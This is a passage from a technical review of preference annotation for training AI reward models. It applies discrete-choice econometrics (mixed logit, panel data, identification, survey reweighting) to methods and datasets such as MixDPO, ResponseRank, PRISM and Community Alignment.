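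Judgments of chatbot responses have no known correct answer to check them against. Suppose most annotators want directness, a minority want warmth, and the two qualities are unrelated in the data. The model will assign a competence near zero to annotators who want warmth, however consistently they choose. It will assign a negative competence to annotators who dislike directness and count their votes backward, so each time they pick a gentle answer over a blunt one, they raise the blunt one's score. Reversing votes is sensible when an annotator deliberately gives wrong answers, but it is a serious mistake when the annotator has different tastes. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreements about values within every country, which suggests that such differences in taste are common, at least on some prompts.

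Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, deal with chatbot users who choose between two answers to their own question. Users know what they wanted, but nobody pays them to read both answers, and some click at random. Cai and Li's idea is to draw the answers from two different language models, one stronger than the other. If a share $p$ of the population would prefer the stronger model's answer to a given prompt, user $j$ picks it with probability

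$$\tfrac12 + \eta_j\big(p - \tfrac12\big),$$

where $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin-tossing to 1 for full attention. Over many prompts, the user's rate of picking the stronger model depends on $\eta_j$ and on the average of $p$, which Cai and Li call $\mu_j$.

They point out that a user's attentiveness can't be separated from $\mu$, the probability that the stronger model wins when the user is fully attentive. A user will pick the stronger model 60% of the time if they are fully attentive and $\mu$ is 0.6, or if their attentiveness is 0.2 and $\mu$ is 1. Their main analysis therefore assumes that $\mu$ is known and the same for everybody. The developer could estimate it by having experts label a few dozen comparisons. If $\mu$ is 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model 62% of the time has an attentiveness of $(0.62 - 0.5)/(0.7 - 0.5) = 0.6$. With 50 expert labels, the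 standard error of $\mu$ is about 0.065. Underestimating $\mu$ by that much would raise the attentiveness estimate to 0.89, and overestimating it by that much would lower the estimate to 0.45. The ranking of users wouldn't change, but the number who pass a fixed threshold would.

The assumption of a common win rate is a bigger problem than sampling error. A careful user whose questions the weaker model handles just as well will pick each model half the time, be assigned an attentiveness of zero and drop out of the training data. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account when win rates differ. That helps when users ask different things, but it helps when they like different things only if the developer already knows each group's tastes, which the data were collected to measure.

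### Estimating the strength of preferences

*MixDPO* borrows the mixed logit directly. Ordinary direct preference optimization multiplies the reward difference between two responses by a fixed number, often 0.1, before applying the logistic function. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, make this number random. Their loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[\sigma(b\,\Delta r)\big],$$

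where $\Delta r$ is the reward difference between the chosen and rejected responses and the strength $b$ follows a lognormal or gamma distribution, whose parameters they learn along with the language model.

The separation depends on three assumptions: everyone shares the same $\Delta r$, $b$ is always positive, and its distribution has the chosen shape. Imai and colleagues state that their model covers disagreement about how strongly to respond to a shared notion of quality, but not disagreement about what quality is. They also draw a new $b$ for each comparison without linking each annotator's choices, so the model in effect replaces the logistic curve with a flatter one and can't identify which annotators have strong preferences.

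On PRISM, with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, the method's answers beat those of the model before preference training 59.6% of the time with a lognormal $b$ and 62.3% with a gamma, compared with 51.1% for ordinary direct preference optimization. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers. On HH-RLHF, the lognormal version did slightly better than the ordinary method (71.7% against 69.3%), but the gamma version did worse (58.2%). The gains on PRISM may well be real, but they needn't come from modeling strength. A flatter curve also puts less weight on choices that contradict a large reward difference, which helps when some labels are mistaken or come from people with other tastes.

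Imai and colleagues also interpret the learned variance of $b$ as a measure of how much preference strength varies within a dataset. It was usually lowest on HH-RLHF. But multiplying every reward difference by a constant and dividing every $b$ by the same constant leaves the loss unchanged, and a language model with the rescaled rewards always exists. The variance of $b$ is therefore no better identified than scale is in a logit. In the gamma runs, the mean of $b$ also ended lower on HH-RLHF, as rescaling alone would produce. The ratio of the standard deviation of $b$ to its mean would at least be unaffected by rescaling.

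Assuming that people share the same tastes can also distort the estimates of those tastes. When Hess and Rose let the Danish travelers differ only in scale, the implied value of an hour's travel time fell to 8.65 kroner, from 37.91 kroner in a plain logit. Models that also let travelers differ in how they weigh time against cost fitted the data far better than either of these.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) in effect follows Hess and Rose's advice to look for information outside the choices. It uses response times, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Some annotators are generally faster than others, so the method compares times only within a group of similar judgments, such as those by a single annotator. It sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model so that faster comparisons tend to get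 larger reward differences. A group with only one comparison contributes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

The method assumes that within each group, a stronger signal goes with a stronger preference. The signal doesn't have to be proportional to the preference, so the method needs no formula for converting response times into utility. With simulated response times, Kaufmann and colleagues needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to match its accuracy.

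The assumption worked less well with real annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 crowdworkers judged each pair of responses. Response times didn't help, perhaps because they included the time workers spent filling in ratings and reasons. Using workers' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking pairs by how much the four workers agreed raised it by 3.0 points.

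Agreement, though, describes the votes on a pair, not how strongly any one person felt. It tracks strength of preference if the workers share the same tastes and differ only by chance, because a large reward difference then produces a lopsided vote. If tastes differ, four people with strong views can split two–two. The method will push the reward difference for a split pair toward zero in either case. With a single reward for everybody, that difference probably should be near zero, so the gain in accuracy makes sense, but it isn't evidence that anyone's preference was weak. The plain Bradley–Terry baseline also didn't use the vote split, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information about each pair.

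### Two anchor questions

A reward model can represent disagreement openly by predicting a spread for each response as well as a mean. In a Gaussian reward model, the utility of a response varies over annotators and occasions as a normal variable with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, so that

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This goes back to Thurstone. Its attraction is that a response everyone finds mediocre and one that half the annotators love and half hate can have the same mean but different spreads, whereas a Bradley–Terry model can register disagreement only by shrinking the difference between scores.

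Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that paired choices don't determine both the mean and standard deviation functions. The choice probabilities stay the same if a constant is added to every mean, as in Bradley–Terry, or if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive number. For example, the better response wins 76% of the time whether the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, or the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 2. In ordinary annotation data, annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could even differ from prompt to prompt, unless the network's structure happens to prevent this.

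Fang and colleagues restore identification with two yes-or-no questions about single responses. Let the questions be whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is good, and let an annotator say yes when their utility for the response exceeds a threshold, $\tau_1$ for acceptable and $\tau_2$ for good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of yes answers and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1 .$$

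Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1. If 84% of annotators call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 0, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 69% call another response acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. Annotators comparing the two responses would split evenly, so the comparison would not show this difference in spread. Asking only whether each response is good would also miss it, because 50% say yes for both.

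This separation depends on thresholds that mean the same thing for every annotator and every prompt. If some annotators are stricter than others, those differences increase the estimated spread, and a response can seem divisive when people disagree only about what counts as "good". The two questions also don't show how much of the spread comes from lasting differences between people and how much from individuals changing their minds. Measuring that requires asking the same people repeatedly.

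Fang and colleagues made the labels from model scores instead of asking people the anchor questions. They took scores from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and cut them at two points. For a reward model trained on MultiPref, adding labels from one of the DeepSeek judges gave 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for plain Bradley–Terry. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, accuracy fell slightly, from 59.3% to 58.2%. A Gaussian model without anchors did about as well as Bradley–Terry overall, as one would expect if choices alone can't determine the spread.

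Much of the improvement may come from the judge's knowledge of which responses are good rather than from identifying the spread. That knowledge would help any reward model. Each response also got only one score, and therefore one pair of labels, so the anchor answers contained no disagreement to measure. The spread that these labels help determine reflects, at least in part, how well the network can predict the judge. The proof doesn't depend on who answers, so a developer could put both questions to several annotators per response, but this would require collecting judgments that most preference datasets lack.

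## Many choices per person and one choice per person

Choice experiments usually produce what econometricians call panel data, which link several choices to each identified person. Preference annotation often produces only a few choices per person, or choices with no record of who made them. If an electricity customer picks the local utility in eleven out of twelve questions, although its price changes between questions, the researcher can conclude that this customer is loyal. Eleven choices of the local utility by eleven different customers wouldn't support that conclusion about any of them, because each might have switched for a lower price.

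### The panel likelihood

Let $L_{nt}(\beta)$ be the logit probability of the option that person $n$ chose in question $t$, if that person's coefficients are $\beta$. The mixed logit gives a sequence of $T$ choices the probability

$$P_n = \int \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} L_{nt}(\beta)\Big] f(\beta \mid \theta)\, d\beta .$$

The product is inside the integral because one set of tastes governs all of a person's answers. An analyst who doesn't know which choices came from the same person has to integrate each choice separately:

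$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \int L_{nt}(\beta)\, f(\beta \mid \theta)\, d\beta .$$

This formula treats each person as if they drew new tastes at random from the population before every question. With $T = 1$ there is only one factor, and both formulas reduce to the cross-sectional likelihood, $\int L_{n1}(\beta) f(\beta \mid \theta)\, d\beta$. Revelt and Train state that $T$ can be as low as 1 in their model, so software will still fit a mixed logit to data with one choice per person.

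In the earlier example, half the population prefers A to B by a utility difference of 2 and half prefers B by the same amount. If each person votes twice on the pair, someone from either half gives the same answer both times with probability $0.88^2 + 0.12^2 = 0.79$, while an indifferent person does so half the time. This population and one made up of indifferent people both split their votes evenly between A and B, so an analyst can distinguish them only by linking each person's two votes, which agree 79% of the time in the first population and 50% in the second.

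Linked choices also show what a particular person wants. Revelt and Train simulated customers who chose among three options and differed in two coefficients, each with a standard deviation of 1 across customers. They gave the estimation method the true population distribution and measured how far its estimates of each customer's coefficients were from the true values.

| Choices per customer | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
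|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in a coefficient (approximate) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

One choice per person removes a tenth of the error, and ten choices remove more than two fifths. Each choice after that removes much less. In practice, a researcher would also have to estimate the population distribution, which is harder when each person has answered only once.

### How many choices each person makes

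Chatbot leaderboards have many voters but few votes from each. For example, LM Arena's January 2024 dataset contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). The table compares this dataset with others.

| Dataset | People | Choices | Choices per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity suppliers | 361 | 4,308 | 11.9 |
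| Danish travelers' routes | 2,197 | 17,020 | 7.7 |
| LM Arena, January 2024 | 90,000 | 240,000 | 2.7 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 8,011 conversations | 5.3 conversations |
| Which of two people looks older | 4,091 | 250,249 | 61 |
| Community Alignment, 200 selected users | 200 | – | typically about 225 |

Annotation panels aren't always short. The paid workers who judged ages and the selected Community Alignment users each made far more choices than any electricity customer. But a panel is useful only if the developer knows who made each choice. PRISM and Community Alignment include participant identifiers. The public release of HH-RLHF gives only the chosen and rejected conversations, so outside researchers can't tell which comparisons came from the same person.

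Having several annotators judge the same pair doesn't replace a link between choices made by the same person. In MultiPref, four workers judge each pair, which shows how often people disagree with one another but not how often the same person would choose differently if asked again.

A long panel of different comparisons differs from repeated votes on one pair. The electricity researchers made each customer's questions quite different, but the answers work as repeated measurements because the same few coefficients apply in every question. For text, an annotator's choice about a poem can help predict their choice about a tax question only if the model represents something the two have in common and the annotator values it similarly in both. Otherwise, even panels as long as Community Alignment's won't help much.

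### What an even split can mean

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what anonymous votes on a single pair can reveal without any assumption about utilities or features. They score a vote for A as $+1$, a vote for B as $-1$ and no preference as $0$. Let $m$ be the average score one person would give if asked the same question many times. Three quantities then describe the population:

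- $\mu$, the mean of $m$ over people, which measures the overall lean toward A;
- $\tau$, the variance of $m$ over people, which measures persistent disagreement;
- $\alpha$, the share of answers that express no preference.

If a survey forces a choice and anyone without a preference flips a fair coin, A wins with probability $(1+\mu)/2$, so anonymous votes determine only $\mu$. An even split could come from a population that wavers, is divided into firm camps, or has no preference.

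| Population | A wins | Two annotators disagree | One annotator gives different answers when asked twice | Annotators abstain when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same annotators again distinguishes wavering from firm camps. Two scores of $+1$ or $-1$ differ with probability $(1 - \mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2])/2$, where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the scores. For two different people the expected product is $\mu^2$, and for one person asked twice it is $\mu^2 + \tau$. Subtracting gives

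$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

so the gap between the two rates of disagreement is half the persistent component. Repeats can't distinguish a wavering population from an indifferent one, but an option to abstain can.

The ambiguity is just as serious when one response wins clearly. If A wins 70% of anonymous votes, $\mu$ is 0.4, and $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 0.84. At the upper end, 70% of people firmly want A and 30% firmly want B. But the same vote could arise if 40% want A, nobody wants B, and the other 60% flip coins. A developer might build a personalized model for the divided population, but for the mostly indifferent one it would make more sense to leave the pair out or ask for a clearer prompt.

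Measuring these quantities separately for every pair would take many votes. Saravanan and colleagues prove bounds on how much data suffices to classify pairs correctly by whether $\tau$ and $\alpha$ exceed chosen thresholds. For one pair whose values are at least 0.15 from the thresholds, guaranteeing a correct classification with 95% probability takes about 27,000 single votes and 6,800 repeated pairs of votes. These bounds are conservative. In the paper's simulations, 512 single votes per pair, with at most 64 repeats and 64 answers that allowed abstention, were enough to classify pairs reliably.

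A developer can estimate the average of $\tau$ over a dataset much more cheaply, because the formula for the gap also holds on average over pairs. For each of 2,000 pairs, the developer could ask one annotator twice and another once. If different annotators disagree on 40% of pairs and the annotators asked twice disagree with themselves on 20%, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3. This would show whether much of the disagreement in the dataset is persistent, but not which pairs are divisive. Persistent disagreement could still come from different readings of the instructions, as Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge, rather than from different values.

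### When the majority and the average disagree

Single votes can also mislead a developer who cares only about the population average. Suppose 70% of people favor A by 1 in log-odds and 30% favor B by 3. A wins

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-3) = 0.512 + 0.014 \approx 53\%$$

of comparisons, but the average utility difference is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, in favor of B. The reason is that the logistic curve flattens. People who favor B by 3 already vote for it 95% of the time, so even if their preference were twice as strong, they could hardly add to its votes. The calculation takes log-odds as a measure of how much people care, and so assumes that everyone has the same scale.

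A population in which everyone favors A by 0.10 would also give A 53% of the votes, and its average favors A. No number of single votes can distinguish these populations. Aiyer and Shao credit this general result to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise concludes that anonymous preferences can't reveal the average reward.

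Aiyer and Shao show that no fixed number of repeated votes per user is always enough to determine which of two language models has the higher average utility. In their setup, each user compares the two models $d$ times on the same task, and each vote is an independent draw with the same probability $p$ of favoring model A. The chance of any particular sequence with $w$ votes for A is $p^w(1-p)^{d-w}$, a polynomial of degree $d$. The votes therefore determine only the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$ over the population, however many users take part. The average utility difference is proportional to the average of $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is not a polynomial in $p$. For any $d$, two populations can produce the same distribution of votes but have average utility differences of opposite sign, provided those averages are close enough to zero.

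They prove that the number of repeats needed grows like $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two of the models being ranked. An obvious method is to estimate each user's utilities, limit the estimates to the range known to be possible, and average them. It needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats, because for a user at the top of the range the errors can only be downward, and averaging over more users doesn't remove that bias. A better method replaces the log-odds for a user who favors A in $w$ of $d$ votes with

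$$H_w - H_{d-w}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k, \quad H_0 = 0,$$

and divides by a known constant that converts log-odds into utility. The average of this quantity equals the first $d$ terms of a series for the log-odds, so the remaining bias shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows.

In the 70/30 population, this method still slightly favors A when each user votes seven times, however many users there are. It gives the correct answer, B, when each user votes eight or more times. Eight votes per user on one comparison is a lot for a dataset like LM Arena's, where the average user voted fewer than three times in total. This difficulty is easy to miss from the logarithm alone, because each extra vote reduces the bias by a smaller fraction when preferences can be very strong.

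Most users may not need to vote many times, though. Aiyer and Shao also give a method that draws a random number of votes for each user, usually small, and gives extra weight to the rare long sequences. In one set of simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 votes per user per task. A leaderboard could do something similar by asking a small share of its users to vote repeatedly.

Assumptions about the population can reduce the number further. If people fall into two groups, each with its own probability of choosing A, there are three unknowns (the two probabilities and the size of one group), and three votes per person identify them. *The Sign Estimator*, a 2026 paper by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, relies on symmetry assumptions, according to Aiyer and Shao. If utility differences are symmetric around their average, the majority and the average always favor the same response, so one vote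 per person is enough to identify it. The 70/30 population isn't symmetric, and a population with an intense minority generally won't be.

### Choosing among three responses

Two remedies are to ask each person more questions and to offer more responses in each question. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people have coefficients $\beta$ and the other half $-\beta$. In a logit model, every pair of responses splits this population's votes evenly whatever the value of $\beta$, so pairwise votes can't distinguish one value from another. They argue that having each person choose among three responses would solve this problem.

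An expansion of the choice probabilities shows why. Let one response have a feature value of $x$ and the others a value of 0, and let the coefficient $\beta$ vary over people. For small $x$, the chance of choosing the response with the feature is

$$\text{one of two:}\quad \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[\beta]\,x - \tfrac1{48}\,\mathbb{E}[\beta^3]\,x^3 + \dots$$

$$\text{one of three:}\quad \tfrac13 + \tfrac29\,\mathbb{E}[\beta]\,x + \tfrac1{27}\,\mathbb{E}[\beta^2]\,x^2 + \dots$$

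The expression for pairs contains only odd powers of $\beta$, so it lacks the $\mathbb{E}[\beta^2]$ term that the analyst needs to calculate the variance of tastes. The expression for three responses includes that term. If half the population has a coefficient of 2 and half $-2$, a response with $x = 1$ wins 43% of the time against two responses without the feature, compared with 33% if everyone is indifferent. The average rises because people who like the feature choose that response far more than a third of the time, while people who dislike it can lower their rate by at most 33 percentage points.

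Pairs are enough in the common case where everyone dislikes high prices. The price coefficient is then negative for everyone, so the population can't contain both $\beta$ and $-\beta$. A choice experiment that includes a price can use this, but text has few features that everyone is sure to like or dislike.

Chidambaram and colleagues overstate their result when they say that paired choices fail for any finite number of observations per user, since their counterexample has only one comparison per user. A second comparison by the same person already distinguishes opposing camps from indifference, as the 79% agreement rate showed. Chidambaram and colleagues also point out that recovering each user's own coefficients takes a number of varied comparisons that grows with the number of parameters in the reward. That would be impractical with thousands of features, but estimating how tastes vary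 over the population doesn't require knowing each person's coefficients.

They tested three-way choices on simulated users, each of whom chose once which phrase suited their personality. Two of the three personality types had exactly opposite tastes. Their method estimates each user's probability of belonging to each group and trains a separate language model for each group, weighting the users' choices by those probabilities. With three phrases instead of two, accuracy for the opposing types rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both, while accuracy for the third type fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types known reached 76% and 77% for the opposing types, so three-way choices closed only part of the gap. Some of the gain may also come from something other than identification, since a choice among three options usually carries more information than a choice between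 two.

Analyzing three-way choices also depends more on the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose an indifferent annotator sees one formal response and two casual ones that are nearly identical. Under the logit model, the formal response wins a third of the time. If the annotator treats the two casual responses as one option, as the commuter treats the red and blue buses, the formal response wins half the time. An analyst who relies on the logit would interpret the formal response's extra votes as evidence that people disagree about formality. Since language models often produce similar responses, developers would need to choose the three responses carefully.

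### Identification from one choice each

An econometrician could object that the mixed logit doesn't require panel data at all. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove that choice data determine the whole distribution of coefficients without assuming that it has a particular shape, such as the normal. The proof needs the products' characteristics to vary only locally. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem, one choice per person is enough if there are infinitely many people and the following conditions hold:

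- people choose among at least three options;
- the options' features can take every combination of values in some region around zero;
- tastes are independent of the features people see;
- the moments of the taste distribution don't grow too fast, which rules out some distributions with very heavy tails.

The objection is correct for a well-designed choice experiment. With enough electricity customers, asking each one a single question would in principle have revealed how tastes vary. The theorem also shows that the problem with single votes depends on which options people chose from, not only on the fact that each person answered once.

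The conditions are much harder to meet with text. The theorem treats the features as known, but a reward model learns its features from the same choices. Learned features have no fixed axes, so there is no single distribution of coefficients to recover until an analyst fixes the axes. Even then, the analyst needs every combination of small differences in the features, and generated responses supply only a narrow and highly correlated selection.

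When annotators write their own prompts, their tastes are also probably related to the responses they see. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that developers assign prompts at random, which is true of some datasets but not of LM Arena or most of PRISM. Repeated choices don't remove this problem, because the panel likelihood also uses the same taste distribution whatever prompts people see.

Even when the spread in tastes is identified in principle, estimating it can take a lot of data. Suppose tastes for a feature average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a response with $x = 0.5$ competes with two that have $x = 0$. Under the logit model, the spread in tastes raises the first response's share of choices from 33.3% to only about 34.2%. About 13,000 people would have to choose once each for that difference to equal two standard errors. If each person instead voted twice on a pair that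 differed by 0.5, about 1,300 people would be enough. Larger feature differences reduce both numbers, but votes linked to the same person give more direct evidence of variation between people.

### Repeated answers and memory

The advantage of repeated votes depends on the votes being independent, given the person's tastes. Saravanan et al. and Aiyer and Shao both assume this. But an annotator who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent or to save effort.

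Suppose everyone is equally likely to choose A or B each time, but 40% of second answers repeat the first from memory. Annotators then disagree with themselves 30% of the time instead of 50%. Different people still disagree 50% of the time, and from this gap of 20 percentage points the developer would estimate $\tau$ at 0.4 when it is really zero. In the 70/30 population, if everyone remembered perfectly, eight votes per person would contain no more information than one, and the estimate would favor A again.

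Repeating a pair also repeats everything about the two texts that the model leaves out, so part of the noise is the same both times. Someone who always picks a response because of one joke will look as consistent as someone with a lasting taste for informality. A new pair with the same difference in formality would distinguish them. Exact repeats therefore measure how stable people's judgments of a particular pair are, while a panel of different pairs is better for measuring tastes for features.

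The same assumption is common in choice experiments, though econometricians have long questioned it. Revelt and Train treat the noise as independent across questions and tastes as constant. They consider this reasonable because customers answered all the questions in one sitting. Salvadé and Hillel say that the errors in one person's successive choices are inevitably correlated. They describe dynamic models that use the person's previous choice as an input, which is missing for the first choice in the data. *Mixed Logit Models*, a set of slides for a New York University course, instead lets the random part of a person's coefficients depend on its value in the previous question, to capture effects such as fatigue. Developers can apply these models to annotation if they record the order of each annotator's choices. They still have to assume a form for the dependence, and it can be hard to tell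 a lasting taste from a habit of repeating earlier choices.

Developers can reduce the problem during data collection by leaving days between repeats and putting other comparisons in between, although a longer delay also gives people time to change their minds. When the aim is to compare two language models rather than two particular texts, the models can write new responses to the same prompt each time, so the annotator has no earlier answer to copy. Some of the variation between votes will then come from differences in the responses.

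Swapping the positions of the responses on a repeat also reveals annotators who always click on the left. They contradict themselves every time, while two such annotators who see the responses in random order disagree only half the time. If annotators disagree with themselves more than with one another, the estimate of $\tau$ is negative. Since a variance can't be negative, a clearly negative estimate shows that the repeated votes weren't independent.

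## Who is asked, and on whose behalf they answer

Enough independent answers from one person can show what that person wants, but not what anyone else wants. The mixed logit gives the probability that "a randomly drawn person" picks an option, and the analyst has to decide which population that person is drawn from.

### Naming the population

A developer usually wants to know what share of some population would prefer the first response in a pair and, over many pairs, how tastes are distributed in that population. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast this with an election, where a fixed group of voters has preferences over a fixed list of candidates. Annotators are a possibly unrepresentative sample from a larger population, and the developer uses their choices to score responses that none of them has seen.

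Choosing the population requires a value judgment that can't be derived from statistics. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, ask whether the population should be the people who regularly use a model or everyone the model affects, and leave the question open. For a tutoring model, a sample of users would be mostly students, while a sample of everyone affected would also include parents and teachers.

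Once the developer has named a population, a probability sample is the most reliable way to learn about it. The researcher draws people at random from a list, so that everyone has a known, positive chance of selection. Selection then doesn't depend on people's tastes, and the remaining error shrinks as the sample grows. In practice, many people decline to take part, which weakens this guarantee.

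Volunteers and hired workers choose whether to take part, and nobody knows how likely each person was to do so. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B prefer response 1. If 80% of annotators belong to group A and 20% to group B, response 1 gets $0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 30 = 62\%$ of the votes. If the population is half A and half B, the true share is 50%.

A general formula gives the size of this error. Let $y$ be 1 for a person who prefers response 1 and 0 for anyone else, and let $\rho$ be the person's chance of becoming an annotator. On average, the annotators' share differs from the population's by

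$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\rho, y)}{\mathbb{E}[\rho]} .$$

If 4% of group A and 1% of group B do annotation work, the covariance is 0.003 and the average of $\rho$ is 0.025, which gives the 12 points. The number of annotators doesn't appear in the formula, so hiring ten times as many people in the same way doesn't change the error. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter give the example of a cyclist annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes, who may be keener than most to label photographs of possible violations and also quicker to see a violation in them.

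Choice experiments often have the same problem, because many researchers recruit respondents from opt-in online panels, whose members signed up to answer surveys for small payments. The designed questions still give sound estimates for the people who answered, but extending those estimates to a population requires assuming that respondents resemble it, as it does with annotators. How much this matters depends on the estimate. If panel members are unusually sensitive to price, the survey will understate what people would pay for every attribute, because each of those estimates is divided by the price coefficient. The value of one attribute relative to another would be unaffected if panel members were otherwise typical. A reward model has no price coefficient, but the same reasoning applies to any feature about which annotators feel unusually strongly.

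### Reweighting and the condition it needs

Survey researchers correct a skewed sample by giving each person in group $g$ the weight

$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{S_g},$$

where $P_g$ is the group's share of the population and $S_g$ its share of the sample. In the example, group A gets $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and group B gets $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. The weighted share for response 1 is then 50%, as it should be. The correction costs some precision. With 1,000 annotators, the weighted estimate is as precise as an estimate from 640 annotators split evenly between the groups.

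Reweighting gives the right answer only if the annotators in each group resemble the rest of their group. Suppose group B is people over 55. Those who do annotation work online are probably more at ease with technology than most people their age, and perhaps 45% of them prefer response 1, compared with 30% of the whole group. The weighted share is then 57.5%, still well above the true 50%. Reweighting can also make the estimate worse. If only half of the annotators from group A prefer response 1, compared with 70% of the whole group, and those from group B are typical, the raw share is 46% and the weighted share is 40%. The raw share is closer because two errors happen to partly offset each other.

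According to Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, weighting works if the researcher has recorded the characteristics that affect both who becomes an annotator and how they label. These may not be the usual demographic ones, and some crowdworkers give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy. Weighting also requires some annotators from every group (overlap), because a group with none has no labels to weight.

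Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested how reweighting affects a trained model. Using 3,000 tweets that many people had labeled for offensive language and hate speech, they simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than average to find a tweet offensive and half were less likely. Some of their training sets had two or three times as many labels from the less likely group as from the other. To correct one of these sets, they repeated labels from the underrepresented group until both groups had the same number.

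For offensive language, models trained on the skewed sets predicted probabilities further from the true share of people who would object, and the error grew with the difference between the groups. Repeating labels removed almost all of this error. But accuracy at yes-or-no classification hardly differed between skewed and balanced sets. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, the correction had no clear benefit except on tweets that divided people nearly evenly. The simulated annotators were typical of their groups by construction, so the experiment shows what the correction can do when annotators are typical, but not how often real annotators are.

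A developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss a skewed pool. Suppose 90% of group A and 60% of group B prefer response 1. Response 1 then gets 84% of the votes from the 80/20 pool and 75% from the balanced population. It wins either way, so accuracy is the same, but the fitted reward difference is 1.66 when it should be 1.10. That overstatement changes the result of training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

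A pooled reward model also gives more weight to annotators who made more comparisons, because every comparison counts equally. HH-RLHF had 115 annotators, but Zhang and colleagues report that 28 of them supplied most of the comparisons, so a pooled model fitted to this dataset mainly describes the judgments of those 28. A developer who knows which annotator made each choice can correct this by giving every annotator the same total weight.

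### The people behind PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM and Community Alignment come closer than most preference datasets to sampling a named population. The table also includes Zhang and colleagues' separate survey of preferences in five countries, for which the polling company YouGov recruited participants.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | Zhang and colleagues' survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 15,000 |
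| Recruited through | Prolific, a marketplace for research participants | A data-labeling company | YouGov |
| Where | UK, US and 33 smaller national studies | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | The same five countries |
| Matched to a population on | Age, gender and ethnicity, in the UK and US only | Age, gender and ethnicity, in a subset of 2,215 | Age, gender, education and region, plus race in the US |
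| Typical workload | 19 comparisons | 67 comparisons | 20 prompts |

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but they do not represent the world's population. Kirk and colleagues say that the participants all speak English and skew white, Western and educated. Only the British and American samples were matched to census data. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study built on the dataset, describes them as samples of 300 people each. Kirk and colleagues found some skew even in these samples and partly corrected for it. Zhang and colleagues count 473 people in the two combined, presumably after that correction.

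Zhang and colleagues wanted the Community Alignment annotators in each country to match its generative AI users by age, gender, ethnicity and education. They gave the labeling company target figures, but the annotators it supplied were far from those targets. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed live help by video call, and many of their annotations arrived late or incomplete. In India, 69% of annotators were men and 74% were under 35. All instructions were in English, which excluded people in every country who knew no English. The researchers ran a second round aimed at underrepresented groups, then used an algorithm to select a balanced subset in each country. Most age, gender and ethnic groups in the subsets are within 5 percentage points of their targets. The researchers gave up on balancing education, and they warn readers not to treat the subsets as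 fully representative.

The condition for reweighting is doubtful even in one of the most careful datasets available, because the over-55s who finished the work had got past an obstacle that stopped others of their age, and may differ from them. The balanced subset is balanced by number of people, but the typical annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. A reward model fitted to that subset is therefore balanced only if the developer also evens out how much each annotator contributes.

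### How much the choice of annotators matters

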